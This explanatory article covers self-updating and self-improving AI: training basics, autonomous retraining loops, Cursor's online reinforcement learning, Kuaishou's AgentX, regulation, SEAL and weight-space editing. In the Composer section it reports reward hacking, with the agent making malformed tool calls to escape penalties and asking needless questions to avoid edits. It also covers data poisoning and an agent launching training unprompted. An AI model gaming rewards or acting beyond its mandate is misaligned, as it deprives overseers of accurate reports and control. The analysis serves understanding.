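# Self-updating and self-improving AI: can a model start its own training, and what does AutoML show?

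## What does it mean for a model to update or improve itself?

Self-improving AI is software that changes itself and performs better as a result. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer, but for most of that time it was speculation. For most AI systems in wide use, developers train a model, stop, and release a fixed copy. Since 2025, though, researchers have built language models that write their own training data, edit their own internals or train other models. An older line of work, automated machine learning (AutoML), uses software to choose parts of a model's design within limits that people set. Judging how far these systems improve themselves requires knowing what a model consists of, what training does to it, and who decides to start training.

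### Weights and training runs

A machine-learning model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that training changes. A small spam filter might have one weight for each word in the dictionary, while a large language model, which predicts how a text continues, has billions. The model's *architecture* is the arrangement of the calculation (how many layers it has and what each one does). Its *hyperparameters* are settings that people fix before training starts.

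Suppose the spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score $s$, then turns the score into a probability of spam, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A message comes in with two words the filter has weights for: "free", at 0.4, and "invoice", at −0.4. The score is 0 and $p$ is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. The recipient marks the message as spam. The *loss* measures how wrong the prediction was, and for a spam message a common choice is $-\ln p$, here 0.693. Training now takes a *gradient step*. It works out how the loss would change if each weight $w$ moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

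$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a hyperparameter. With $\eta = 0.1$, both weights go up by 0.05, $p$ rises to 0.525 and the loss drops to 0.644. A *training run* repeats this update over many examples. Language models use the same kind of arithmetic, but the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next.

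A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the model on those. Any claim that a system has improved depends on this *held-out test*.

Language models are trained in stages. The first stage uses raw text, and *post-training* then turns the result into a useful assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these is *fine-tuning*, which takes more gradient steps on a smaller, chosen set of data. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. For example, a single layer's weights might form a grid $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin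 grids, giving $W + BA$, where $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Only the 65,536 numbers in $A$ and $B$ need training, one for every 256 in $W$.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own scored attempts, so it needs no example answer to copy. The model writes, say, eight solutions to a maths problem, a checker finds that three are right, and the training step makes those three more likely. Each attempt's score is called its reward.

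### Why a released model stays frozen

Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes static training, where a team trains a model once and serves it for a while, from dynamic training, where the team retrains it continuously or often. Language models mostly use static training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as unable to keep acquiring new capabilities beyond their immediate context.

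That last qualification matters, because anyone who has used a chatbot has seen it pick things up. Tell it your dog's name and it will use the name ten minutes later. No weight has changed. The name sits in the *context window*, the stretch of text that the model can draw on while it writes, and when the session ends the name is gone. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has what it learned in training and what is in front of it now, with nothing to carry the second over into the first. (Some chat products soften this by saving notes and pasting them into the next conversation. That is still text going in at the front.)

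Cost is one reason not to train a model continuously. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues call full retraining on an expanded data set impractical for frequent updates. Repeated small updates, whether by fine-tuning or LoRA, cost less but often lead to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the model loses old abilities as it learns new material.

Another reason not to change a model after release is the loss of certification, which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks above computing time. After release, a model gathers a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of these refer to one exact set of numbers, so strictly none of them applies once the numbers change. This reason may well outlast the other two. Computing gets cheaper, and someone may find a way to prevent forgetting, but a changed model will still need to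 be tested again.

### The six decisions

Whether a model could start its own training is several questions, because a training run involves six decisions that differ a lot in difficulty. One example of a training run is an email provider's nightly retraining of its spam filter.

| Decision | In the nightly spam filter |
|---|---|
| When to start | A timer starts the run at 2 a.m. |
| What goal | Engineers chose it: catch spam, let real mail through |
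| What data | Engineers chose the messages that users marked in the past month |
| What method | Engineers chose the architecture, the loss and the learning rate |
| How to check the result | Engineers chose a held-out test of 10,000 messages |
| Whether to release it | Engineers wrote the rule: the new filter replaces the old one if it makes fewer errors |

The run starts, finishes, passes its test and puts a new filter into service while everyone is asleep. People set a timer that starts the run without anyone asking for it that night, but this automates only the first decision. People made the other five decisions when they built the system, and the software carries them out. So a process can run with no human present even when people have made almost all the decisions in advance.

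Some parts of the table are harder to hand over to a program than others. A program could easily choose the data, for instance by picking the messages that the current filter classifies with the least confidence. Having it choose the goal would be much stranger, because the filter would have to expand its own job, say to include blocking newsletters that nobody reads. If the program also chose its own test, it could choose an easy one.

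### Four things that can change

Much of the confusion about self-improvement comes from using one phrase for four different events. It is easiest to see with an *agent*, a language model that acts in steps and uses tools such as a command line. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

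Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\Sigma$ denotes everything around the model: prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and the control logic $g$ that decides what runs when. The survey calls $\Sigma$ the scaffold. Engineers often say *harness*, meaning the code that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions.

The lightest kind of update changes only the text in the prompt or memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights handled simulated banking requests, and after each episode the system distilled what had happened into written rules that the agents could look up later. With only pass-or-fail verdicts as feedback, the success rate rose to 1.6 times that of a control that could search the bank's complete policy documents. With corrections, it rose to 2.6 times, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved. Because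 the weights never changed, deleting the rules would remove the gain.

Changing the harness means changing code, for example by adding a tool, altering how the agent searches its memory, or adding a loop that makes it test an answer before submitting it. *HarnessX* (2026) points out that methods which tune only the prompt don't change any of this code. An agent that can program may write such changes itself, but its model stays the same.

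Changing the weights usually takes a training run. Ren and colleagues write that weight changes have stable, global effects, while scaffold changes are quicker, cheaper and easier to undo. *SIA* (2026) combines the two, revising an agent's harness until the gains level off and only then updating the weights.

The fourth event is the design of a successor. An AI system helps to build a new model, perhaps with a different architecture and with weights trained from scratch. The old model does not change, so "self-improvement" is a loose name for this.

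All four can go by similar names. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) counts an agent as self-evolving if it can use its own experience to make lasting changes to any of its internal states, whether weights, instructions or stored memories. This definition is reasonable, but it means an agent can count as "self-evolving" without any further training.

### Updating, improving, and improving at improving

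A *self-updating* system changes its own weights or code, whether or not the changes help. It is *self-improving* if the changes raise its performance on tests it did not train on. For *recursive self-improvement*, the changes must also make the system better at producing the next improvement.

An experiment from November 2026 shows the difference between a model updating itself and improving itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models of several sizes access to their own weights and asked them to edit the numbers directly, without gradient steps. The 9-billion-weight model updated itself, but its edit reduced its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-weight model improved itself with one edit, which raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Neither result is recursive, because every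 session began from the original weights and an edited model never made the next edit.

Repeated gains can be mistaken for recursive improvement. If a system gains five points in each of three successive rounds, the same procedure may simply have worked three times. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point about the whole field. They write that repeated optimisation is not enough to establish recursive improvement, and that better scores on a task are a different finding from a better way of producing updates. One direct check would be to have the old and new versions each improve a copy of the same third model, on the same computing budget, and compare the results. A spam filter would fail this check, because it could get better at catching spam every night for ten years without getting any better at training spam filters.

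### From Turing to AutoML

On 20 February 1947, Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE, an early computer then in development. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* page lists it as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) asked the audience to imagine a machine whose instructions could modify those same instructions. After a time they might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did useful work, like a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added more unaided. Turing said that we want a machine that learns from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far." Fan and colleagues open their paper with this passage but stop quoting just before that last clause. The clause matters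 because a machine that can rewrite itself still needs some way to tell which rewrites are worth keeping. Turing thought the machine would need contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards.

The statistician I. J. Good made the subject famous with an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument is recursive and concerns a machine's successors, but as Ren and colleagues note, it contains no procedure. Later theorists proposed some, such as the Gödel machine of 2003, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would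 be beneficial. The practical field grew out of a more modest aim. Choosing an algorithm and tuning its hyperparameters is tedious expert work, and researchers wanted software to do it. In 2013 a program called Auto-WEKA made both choices together for whatever data set the user supplied, and by 2014 AutoML had its own workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

AutoML in this form takes over only one decision in the table, the choice of method, and it chooses only among options that people have listed. Good's machine would make all six decisions. Which of them can engineers hand over with existing tools, as the email provider did with its timer, and which need something nobody yet knows how to build?

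## What would it take for a model to start its own training?

Starting a training run is the easiest of the six decisions to hand over, because it takes only ordinary software. A language model is a file of numbers that another program runs to produce text, so it can't start anything by itself. But in an agent, the harness turns some of that text into commands. An agent that can run a program to list the files in a folder can also run one that trains a network, provided a few other conditions are met.

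### The parts of the loop

Suppose a company uses a language model with 8 billion weights to route customers' emails to the right department. Staff check 1,000 emails each week, and the model normally gets 5% of them wrong. Then the company launches a new product, customers write about it in terms that were not in the model's training data, and the weekly error rate rises to 8%.

To respond without a person, the system needs a *trigger*, such as a timer or, as here, a limit on the error. It also needs a way to submit a training job. On one machine, a script is enough. On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler queues jobs and runs each one when hardware becomes free. Some companies sell training as an online service that accepts a file of examples and a few settings.

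The training job needs permission, usually a digital key tied to a billing account. People can keep a good deal of control by setting a spending cap on the key or limiting it to one kind of job. The job also needs computing power, in this case one rented GPU (the type of chip used for most AI training).

The training program must be able to read the model's weights and write a new version, though the model itself never has to inspect them. A company that has downloaded an open model can do this, but one that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't hold the weights and can train the model only if the developer sells that service. An agent running on a rented model may therefore have every other part of the training loop and still be unable to change itself.

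Last come a test and a swap. The swap is trivial, because the server loads its weights from some location and pointing it at a new file changes the model for everyone. A sensible engineer keeps the old file. The whole loop fits in a few lines:

```
every Monday at 02:00:
    error = error_rate(live_model, last_week_checked)
    if error > 0.07:                                  # trigger
        job = submit(train_lora, start=live_model,    # job
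                     data=recent_emails,
                     key=training_key,                # permission
                     gpus=1, max_hours=4)             # computing power
        new_model = wait_for(job)
        fixed, broken = compare(live_model, new_model,
                                held_out_1000)        # test
        if fixed - broken > 1.64 * sqrt(fixed + broken):
            save_copy(live_model)
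            live_model = new_model                    # swap
```

### What one run costs, and how far to trust it

The company's mail system logs where each email finally ended up, which supplies 20,000 recent examples. At 500 word fragments each, three passes over them come to 30 million fragments. LoRA training takes roughly four arithmetic operations per weight per fragment, two to run the model and two to carry the error back through it:

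$$4 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \approx 9.6 \times 10^{17}$$

A GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations a second finishes the computation in about 53 minutes. If it rents for $3 an hour and the job takes two hours including loading and testing, the bill is $6. The labels cost more, because a person needs more than eight hours to check 1,000 emails at 30 seconds each.

Whether the trigger should have fired depends on how many emails staff checked. An error rate $p$ measured on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 5% error rate and 1,000 emails, that is 0.7 percentage points. A jump of three points is over four times as large, so it is almost certainly real. If staff had checked only 100 emails, a model whose true error rate was still 5% would show 8% or more about one week in eight, and the system would keep paying for unnecessary retraining.

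In the release test, suppose the old model gets 80 of the 1,000 held-out emails wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong, fixing 30 of the old model's mistakes and making 10 new ones. Because both models are tested on the same emails, only the 40 that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. The gain is 2 percentage points with a standard error of $\sqrt{30+10}/1000$, or 0.6 points, so the true gain probably lies between 0.8 and 3.2 points.

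Releasing a new model whenever it makes fewer errors than the old one is much too lax. With 40 emails in dispute, a new model that is no better would still make fewer errors about 44% of the time. The rule in the code requires at least 26 fixes out of 40, which an equally good model achieves about 4% of the time. Even then, a company that retrained weekly would expect about two undeserved releases a year. The held-out emails should also cover the older products, since fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new examples don't exercise.

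In this loop, the program starts the training run and releases the result without human approval, but it does both according to rules that people wrote.

### Three meanings of "initiate"

People sometimes say a model initiates its own training when a fixed rule triggers it, as with the email router. The model has no part in the decision. Products like the spam filter have used such rules for years, and nobody disputes that they work.

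A model can also start a training run because someone told it to improve something. For example, an agent told to "get the routing error back under 5%" might choose training over rewriting the prompt. Researchers already use benchmarks to test agents on launching training jobs, and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, agents' proposals lead to training jobs on the company's platform.

The third meaning is that a model decides unprompted that it needs training. What counts as unprompted is partly a matter of definition, because a model computes only when a program runs it, and an agent always has some instructions. A workable criterion is that nobody mentioned training and the task did not obviously call for it. An agent told to keep the email queue short would qualify if it noticed the errors, found a usable key and submitted a training job. Researchers could test for this by giving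 many agents the same task and the same key, setting up the test so that training would help only half of them, and logging which ones submitted jobs. A product that engineers built to retrain can't supply this evidence.

Nothing in the loop would stop such an agent, since it would use the same key and scheduler. Diagnosing the problem is harder. Routing errors might rise because a software update started cutting off the ends of emails, in which case training would be the wrong remedy.

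### Products that learn from their users

Recommender systems, which choose what an app shows next, have long retrained on fresh clicks because the catalogue and people's tastes keep changing. Fewer language models do this, and the best-described examples come from Cursor, a code editor now owned by SpaceX. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept its agent harness, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

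Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they turned users' reactions into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

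so the best policy is to show a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The method needs reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older version describe a model that no longer exists. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users before it could take the next training step, and a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiply the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved. The gain lay in sparing people suggestions they didn't want.

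The company then applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of word fragments from live use, converted users' responses into rewards, adjusted all of the model's weights and tested the new version for regressions. If the results were good, it released that version, as often as every five hours. In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error.

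Composer's training twice led to *reward hacking*, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. At first the engineers discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. A malformed call therefore let Composer avoid the negative reward for a failed attempt, and training made such calls more common on hard tasks. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on edits and questions carried no penalty. Its editing rate fell sharply. The engineers changed the reward each time.

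Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to hide, since real users notice when the agent doesn't help. That is plausible for the malformed calls. But the engineers caught the drop in editing by monitoring the model, and the drop didn't show up in the reward. So a loop that runs every five hours still seems to need someone to monitor the model.

In principle, this loop doesn't require proprietary technology. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for an open-source version, which records what users accept and reject, trains on those decisions, and deploys the new model if it wins a live comparison. Users' data can also reach a model more slowly, through conventional training. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together on trillions of word fragments of Cursor data.

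### AgentX: agents that run the experiments

At Kuaishou, agents propose changes to the recommender, write the code, run A/B tests (which show different versions to different groups of users) and store the lessons. *AgentX* (2026) reports that three copies of the system produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went live as tests and 10 did well enough for full release. Eight of the ten concerned the main video feed and together raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%. The other two, in local services, brought in over 100 million yuan of annualised revenue.

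Human engineers had better ideas, with 5.1% reaching release compared with 2.7% of AgentX's. But each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, so the system produced 3.7 times the gain in app time per week.

These figures provide little evidence about training, though, because the feed experiments changed the recommender's strategy. In the showcase example, the agents added a term to a scoring formula to favour videos that people share, save or replay. The first version barely changed watch time. After a live test, the agents added a quality threshold and adjusted the weighting for each user's activity, and watch time rose by 0.071%.

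A separate study in the same work covers training. The agents reproduced recommender designs from 113 published papers, then combined parts of the best into 214 new experiments. Of the 180 that finished, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model on public data. Offline tests helped to select 22 designs for live tests, but only 5 of those came out positive. Two qualified for release, raising the time spent on live streams by 0.865%.

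In these runs, language models write the proposals and the code, but an ordinary program submits the job, waits for it and reads the score from the log, because one invented score could mislead every later round. Each proposal must also state in advance what the training log should show if the idea works as claimed. In one case the score improved by 0.0003, but the log showed that the new component's output had stayed near zero throughout training, so the system did not count the gain. A one-line repair then produced an improvement of 0.0022.

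AgentX also updates itself, but only its harness. It rewrites one agent's instructions at a time and keeps the new version if it scores better on replayed tasks. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the weights that change belong to the recommender, a different model.

| Decision | Cursor's Composer loop | AgentX's model study |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | The cycle repeats, as often as every five hours | Software starts a run for each proposal |
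| What goal | Engineers write the reward | Engineers choose the score to raise |
| What data | Engineers choose which user interactions count | Engineers choose the data sets |
| What method | Engineers | Agents, drawing on published designs |
| How to check the result | Engineers' test suites | Fixed code, then live tests |
| Whether to release it | Cursor, if the tests go well | A launch review |

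### Why most models stay frozen

Cursor's approach is unusual. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their account of Tab that most other providers release a new model only every few months. GitHub's Copilot assistant has a similar model for suggesting edits, which GitHub improves through separate releases.

Testing is the main obstacle. A model that changes every five hours goes through about 67 versions in two weeks, so outside testers who took two weeks to examine one version would finish long after it had been replaced. Cursor can rely on automatic tests, partly because a programmer can reject a bad edit, but relying on them is harder to defend for a model that gives medical advice.

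Results also become harder to reproduce. If a customer reports a bad answer, the engineers need the exact version that gave it, which may have been live for only one afternoon. Researchers who measure a model in March want to find the same model in June. A provider can archive every version, but it also has to record which one answered each request.

Privacy is another problem. A company can delete an email from its database, but once a model has trained on it, the email's influence is spread across many weights. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. The sure remedy is to go back to a version from before the email arrived and retrain without it. In a continuous loop, every later version also carries that influence.

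Another problem is poisoned input, which is examples that someone plants to change what a model learns. The usual cautionary example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Some of the worst posts appeared because users told Tay to repeat their words and it did, which requires no learning, although the usual account is that Twitter users taught it to be racist. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain how Tay learned from conversations, so it is unclear whether anybody changed its weights. Tay is therefore rather weak evidence about poisoned training, though it is good evidence that people will attack a public system within hours.

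Poisoning is still a risk for the email router. An attacker could send messages containing an unusual phrase and get them logged under the wrong department. If the phrase occurs in one genuine email in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 held-out emails contains it. In that case, the poisoned model would pass its test.

The $6 job is a misleading guide to what this kind of product needs. Each user reaction is a noisy signal, so Cursor's method needs large batches of reactions to the latest version. Cursor could collect them because Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. A product with a few thousand users could afford the GPU but would wait a long time for the data.

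### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

Medical devices show how a regulator can allow updates without approving each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

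The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. These parts match four of the six decisions almost exactly (data, method, check and release), and the manufacturer settles all four before the first retraining. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, which found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had no predetermined change control plan.

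The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, if a lender's model rejects everyone from a certain district, the lender never finds out who would have repaid, so the next training run has no data to correct the mistake. Cursor's Tab has a harmless version of this problem, since users can't accept a suggestion that the model never shows. Recital 155 adds that monitoring after release is key to dealing with the risks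 of systems that continue to learn.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases to December 2027 or later.

These provisions don't apply to Cursor's five-hour cycle, because a code editor is neither a medical device nor one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. Where they do apply, they suit a loop like the email router's, in which people have written down the trigger, the data, the test and the release rule. A model that chose a new goal for its own training would fall outside any such plan, and the manufacturer would have to go back to the regulator.

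## Can a model decide how its own weights change?

Engineers choose the examples and the learning rate before the email router retrains, and the language model contributes only its old weights. But training examples are text, so a language model could in principle write the examples for its own next update, and perhaps choose the settings too. Researchers at MIT built such a system in 2025. In November 2026, two groups had language models work out new weight values by reasoning about them, without any training.

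### SEAL's two loops

The 2025 system is called SEAL. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of studying the raw material. Each task has a context $C$, such as an encyclopedia passage, and a test $\tau$, such as questions about that passage. The model reads the context and writes a *self-edit*, meaning training data (and in one experiment, training settings) for an update of its own weights. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the self-edit might add that construction began in 1924. An ordinary program then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, using LoRA:

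$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE})$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\theta'$ the updated weights and SE the self-edit. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the text it trains on. This update is the inner loop.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. After each inner update, the program tests $\theta'$ on $\tau$, records a reward $r$, discards $\theta'$ and goes back to $\theta$. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

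$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SE}\sim \mathrm{LM}_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(\mathrm{SE},\tau,\theta)\,\big]$$

The two averages are over the tasks and over the self-edits that the model might write for each one. The weights enter the formula twice, because they determine both which self-edits the model writes and how much each one improves it. For example, a list of dates helps only a model that hasn't already learned them. Rewards measured on an older version of the model therefore go out of date, and SEAL has to measure them again on the current version, much as Cursor could use only reactions to the latest version of Tab.

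Zweiger and colleagues first tried PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods for language models. Both raise the probability of attempts that score better than expected and lower it for attempts that score worse. Training was unstable with either method, and the paper does not explain why. Noise in the reward may have contributed. A program that checks maths answers always gives the same answer the same score, whereas SEAL's reward comes from fine-tuning the model and then testing it on a handful of questions, and repeating the run can change the score.

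They switched to ReST-EM, which is simpler. The model writes several self-edits for each context, the program keeps the ones that helped, and the model fine-tunes on those as if a person had supplied them as examples. (EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between sampling and fitting.) With a reward of 1 for each self-edit kept and 0 for the rest, the gradient of $J$, estimated from $K$ self-edits, is approximately

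$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\mathrm{SE}_k\mid C_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for the $k$-th self-edit, $C_k$ is its context and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes it. Any self-edit with zero reward drops out of the sum. What remains is the gradient for ordinary fine-tuning on the successful self-edits, so filtering and then fine-tuning does raise $J$. The approximation lies in treating each reward as a fixed number, although it really depends on $\theta$. Nothing in this procedure pushes the weights away from a failed attempt, which is probably one reason it was steadier.

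### Learning facts from a passage

In the first experiment, the model had to learn a passage and then answer questions about it without seeing it. Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a public set of passages with questions and answers. The prompt asked the model to list implications of the passage. In each of two rounds of ReST-EM, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program fine-tuned on every self-edit three times to reduce noise, and kept the best of the five. The researchers then tested the result on 974 questions about 200 other passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

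| Training data | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Self-edits after SEAL's training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model could answer these questions when the passage was in its prompt, but fine-tuning on the raw passage did almost nothing to help it answer them later without the text. This suggests that training on a document once or twice may not be enough for a model to learn it. Training on several restatements of the facts worked better, and two rounds of reinforcement learning added another 7.3 points.

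Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's data beat data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With one passage at a time, the lead is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974. The standard error of a single score on that many questions is about 1.6 points, so the result is better described as a tie. The small model had also been trained on exactly this kind of test, and GPT-4.1 had not. The lead of 4.4 points with 200 passages is more convincing, although SEAL's lead over the untrained model shrinks to 2.8 points there. Each passage in that version contributed five self-edits instead of one, so the quantity of data may explain part of the result. In a separate test, asking for longer self-edits also raised accuracy, and reinforcement learning added a similar margin on top.

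In the example Zweiger and colleagues published, training made the self-edits more detailed. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, so they suggest that the model quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into small, easily learned facts.

### Test-time training and the puzzle experiment

SEAL's inner loop is a form of *test-time training*, in which a program adapts a model's weights to one input just before the model answers it. The change is usually temporary. The method is well suited to puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the model must produce the missing half of a new pair. The complete pairs are too few to train on, so the program makes more by rotating, flipping or resizing the given grids. It fine-tunes the model briefly on the enlarged set before the model attempts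 the new grid.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had shown that combining such an update with examples in the prompt works better than the examples alone. Their version used one set of human-chosen settings for every puzzle, whereas SEAL lets the model choose the settings. Here the self-edit is a short form in which the model chooses from options that people wrote: which of four kinds of extra example to include, which parts of the text count towards the loss, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data.

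This experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights. The model filled in 15 forms for each of 11 training puzzles, and one round of ReST-EM reinforced the forms that led to a correct answer, excluding any that needed more than 375 training steps. The model then filled in five forms for each of eight other puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before the reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the eight puzzles without a weight update.

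The best human-made settings scored 100%, but only because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that those settings could solve. For the same reason, the model's 72.5% is not an ARC score and is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole benchmark. There were also only eight test puzzles, and one set of human-made settings solves them all, so the model could have gone from 20% to 72.5% by learning one good set of settings and using it for every puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues suggest as much when they defend the small training set as enough for "learning a fixed self-edit". Applying the settings that worked best on the training puzzles to all eight test puzzles would show whether the model gains anything by choosing settings for each one.

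### What SEAL needs from people

Each reward in the passage experiment takes 30 to 45 seconds to compute, because the program must fine-tune a model and test it. One round needed 750 rewards, which took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Comparing a maths answer with the correct one takes a fraction of a second, so large-scale reinforcement learning takes far less compute with that kind of reward.

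People also have to supply a test with every passage used to teach a SEAL model to write good self-edits. SQuAD's passages come with questions and answers, but a company's new product manual does not. Once the model has learned the skill, it can write a self-edit for the manual and train on it without any questions, but then nobody knows whether the update worked. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, though it would then be grading itself. They also found that over a series of updates, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages.

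### A large model edits a small one

In SEAL, the model chooses what to train on, and the training program uses gradient descent to calculate which weights to change and by how much. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a frontier model could work out the weight changes too. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, better at maths without training it. Astra could run code on the small model's weights and request a limited number of trial runs.

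It found that the small model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. It traced this repetition to one pattern of activity produced by two layers, then subtracted that pattern from 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The edit did not teach the small model any mathematics. According to Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, and Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removes an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. In their control on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra could raise the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. A much simpler remedy was to turn off Qwen3.5-0.8B's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The model ships with that mode off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on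 Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reported that the unedited model scored 44% to 52% in an independent re-run with the mode off. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) also reported that changing the settings recovers much of the performance.

It is also unclear how reliably Astra could repeat this result. Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues ran it only once for each budget of trial runs. It reached 48.1% with 50 trial runs but only 14.1% with 25, and a second attempt at either budget might have produced a different result.

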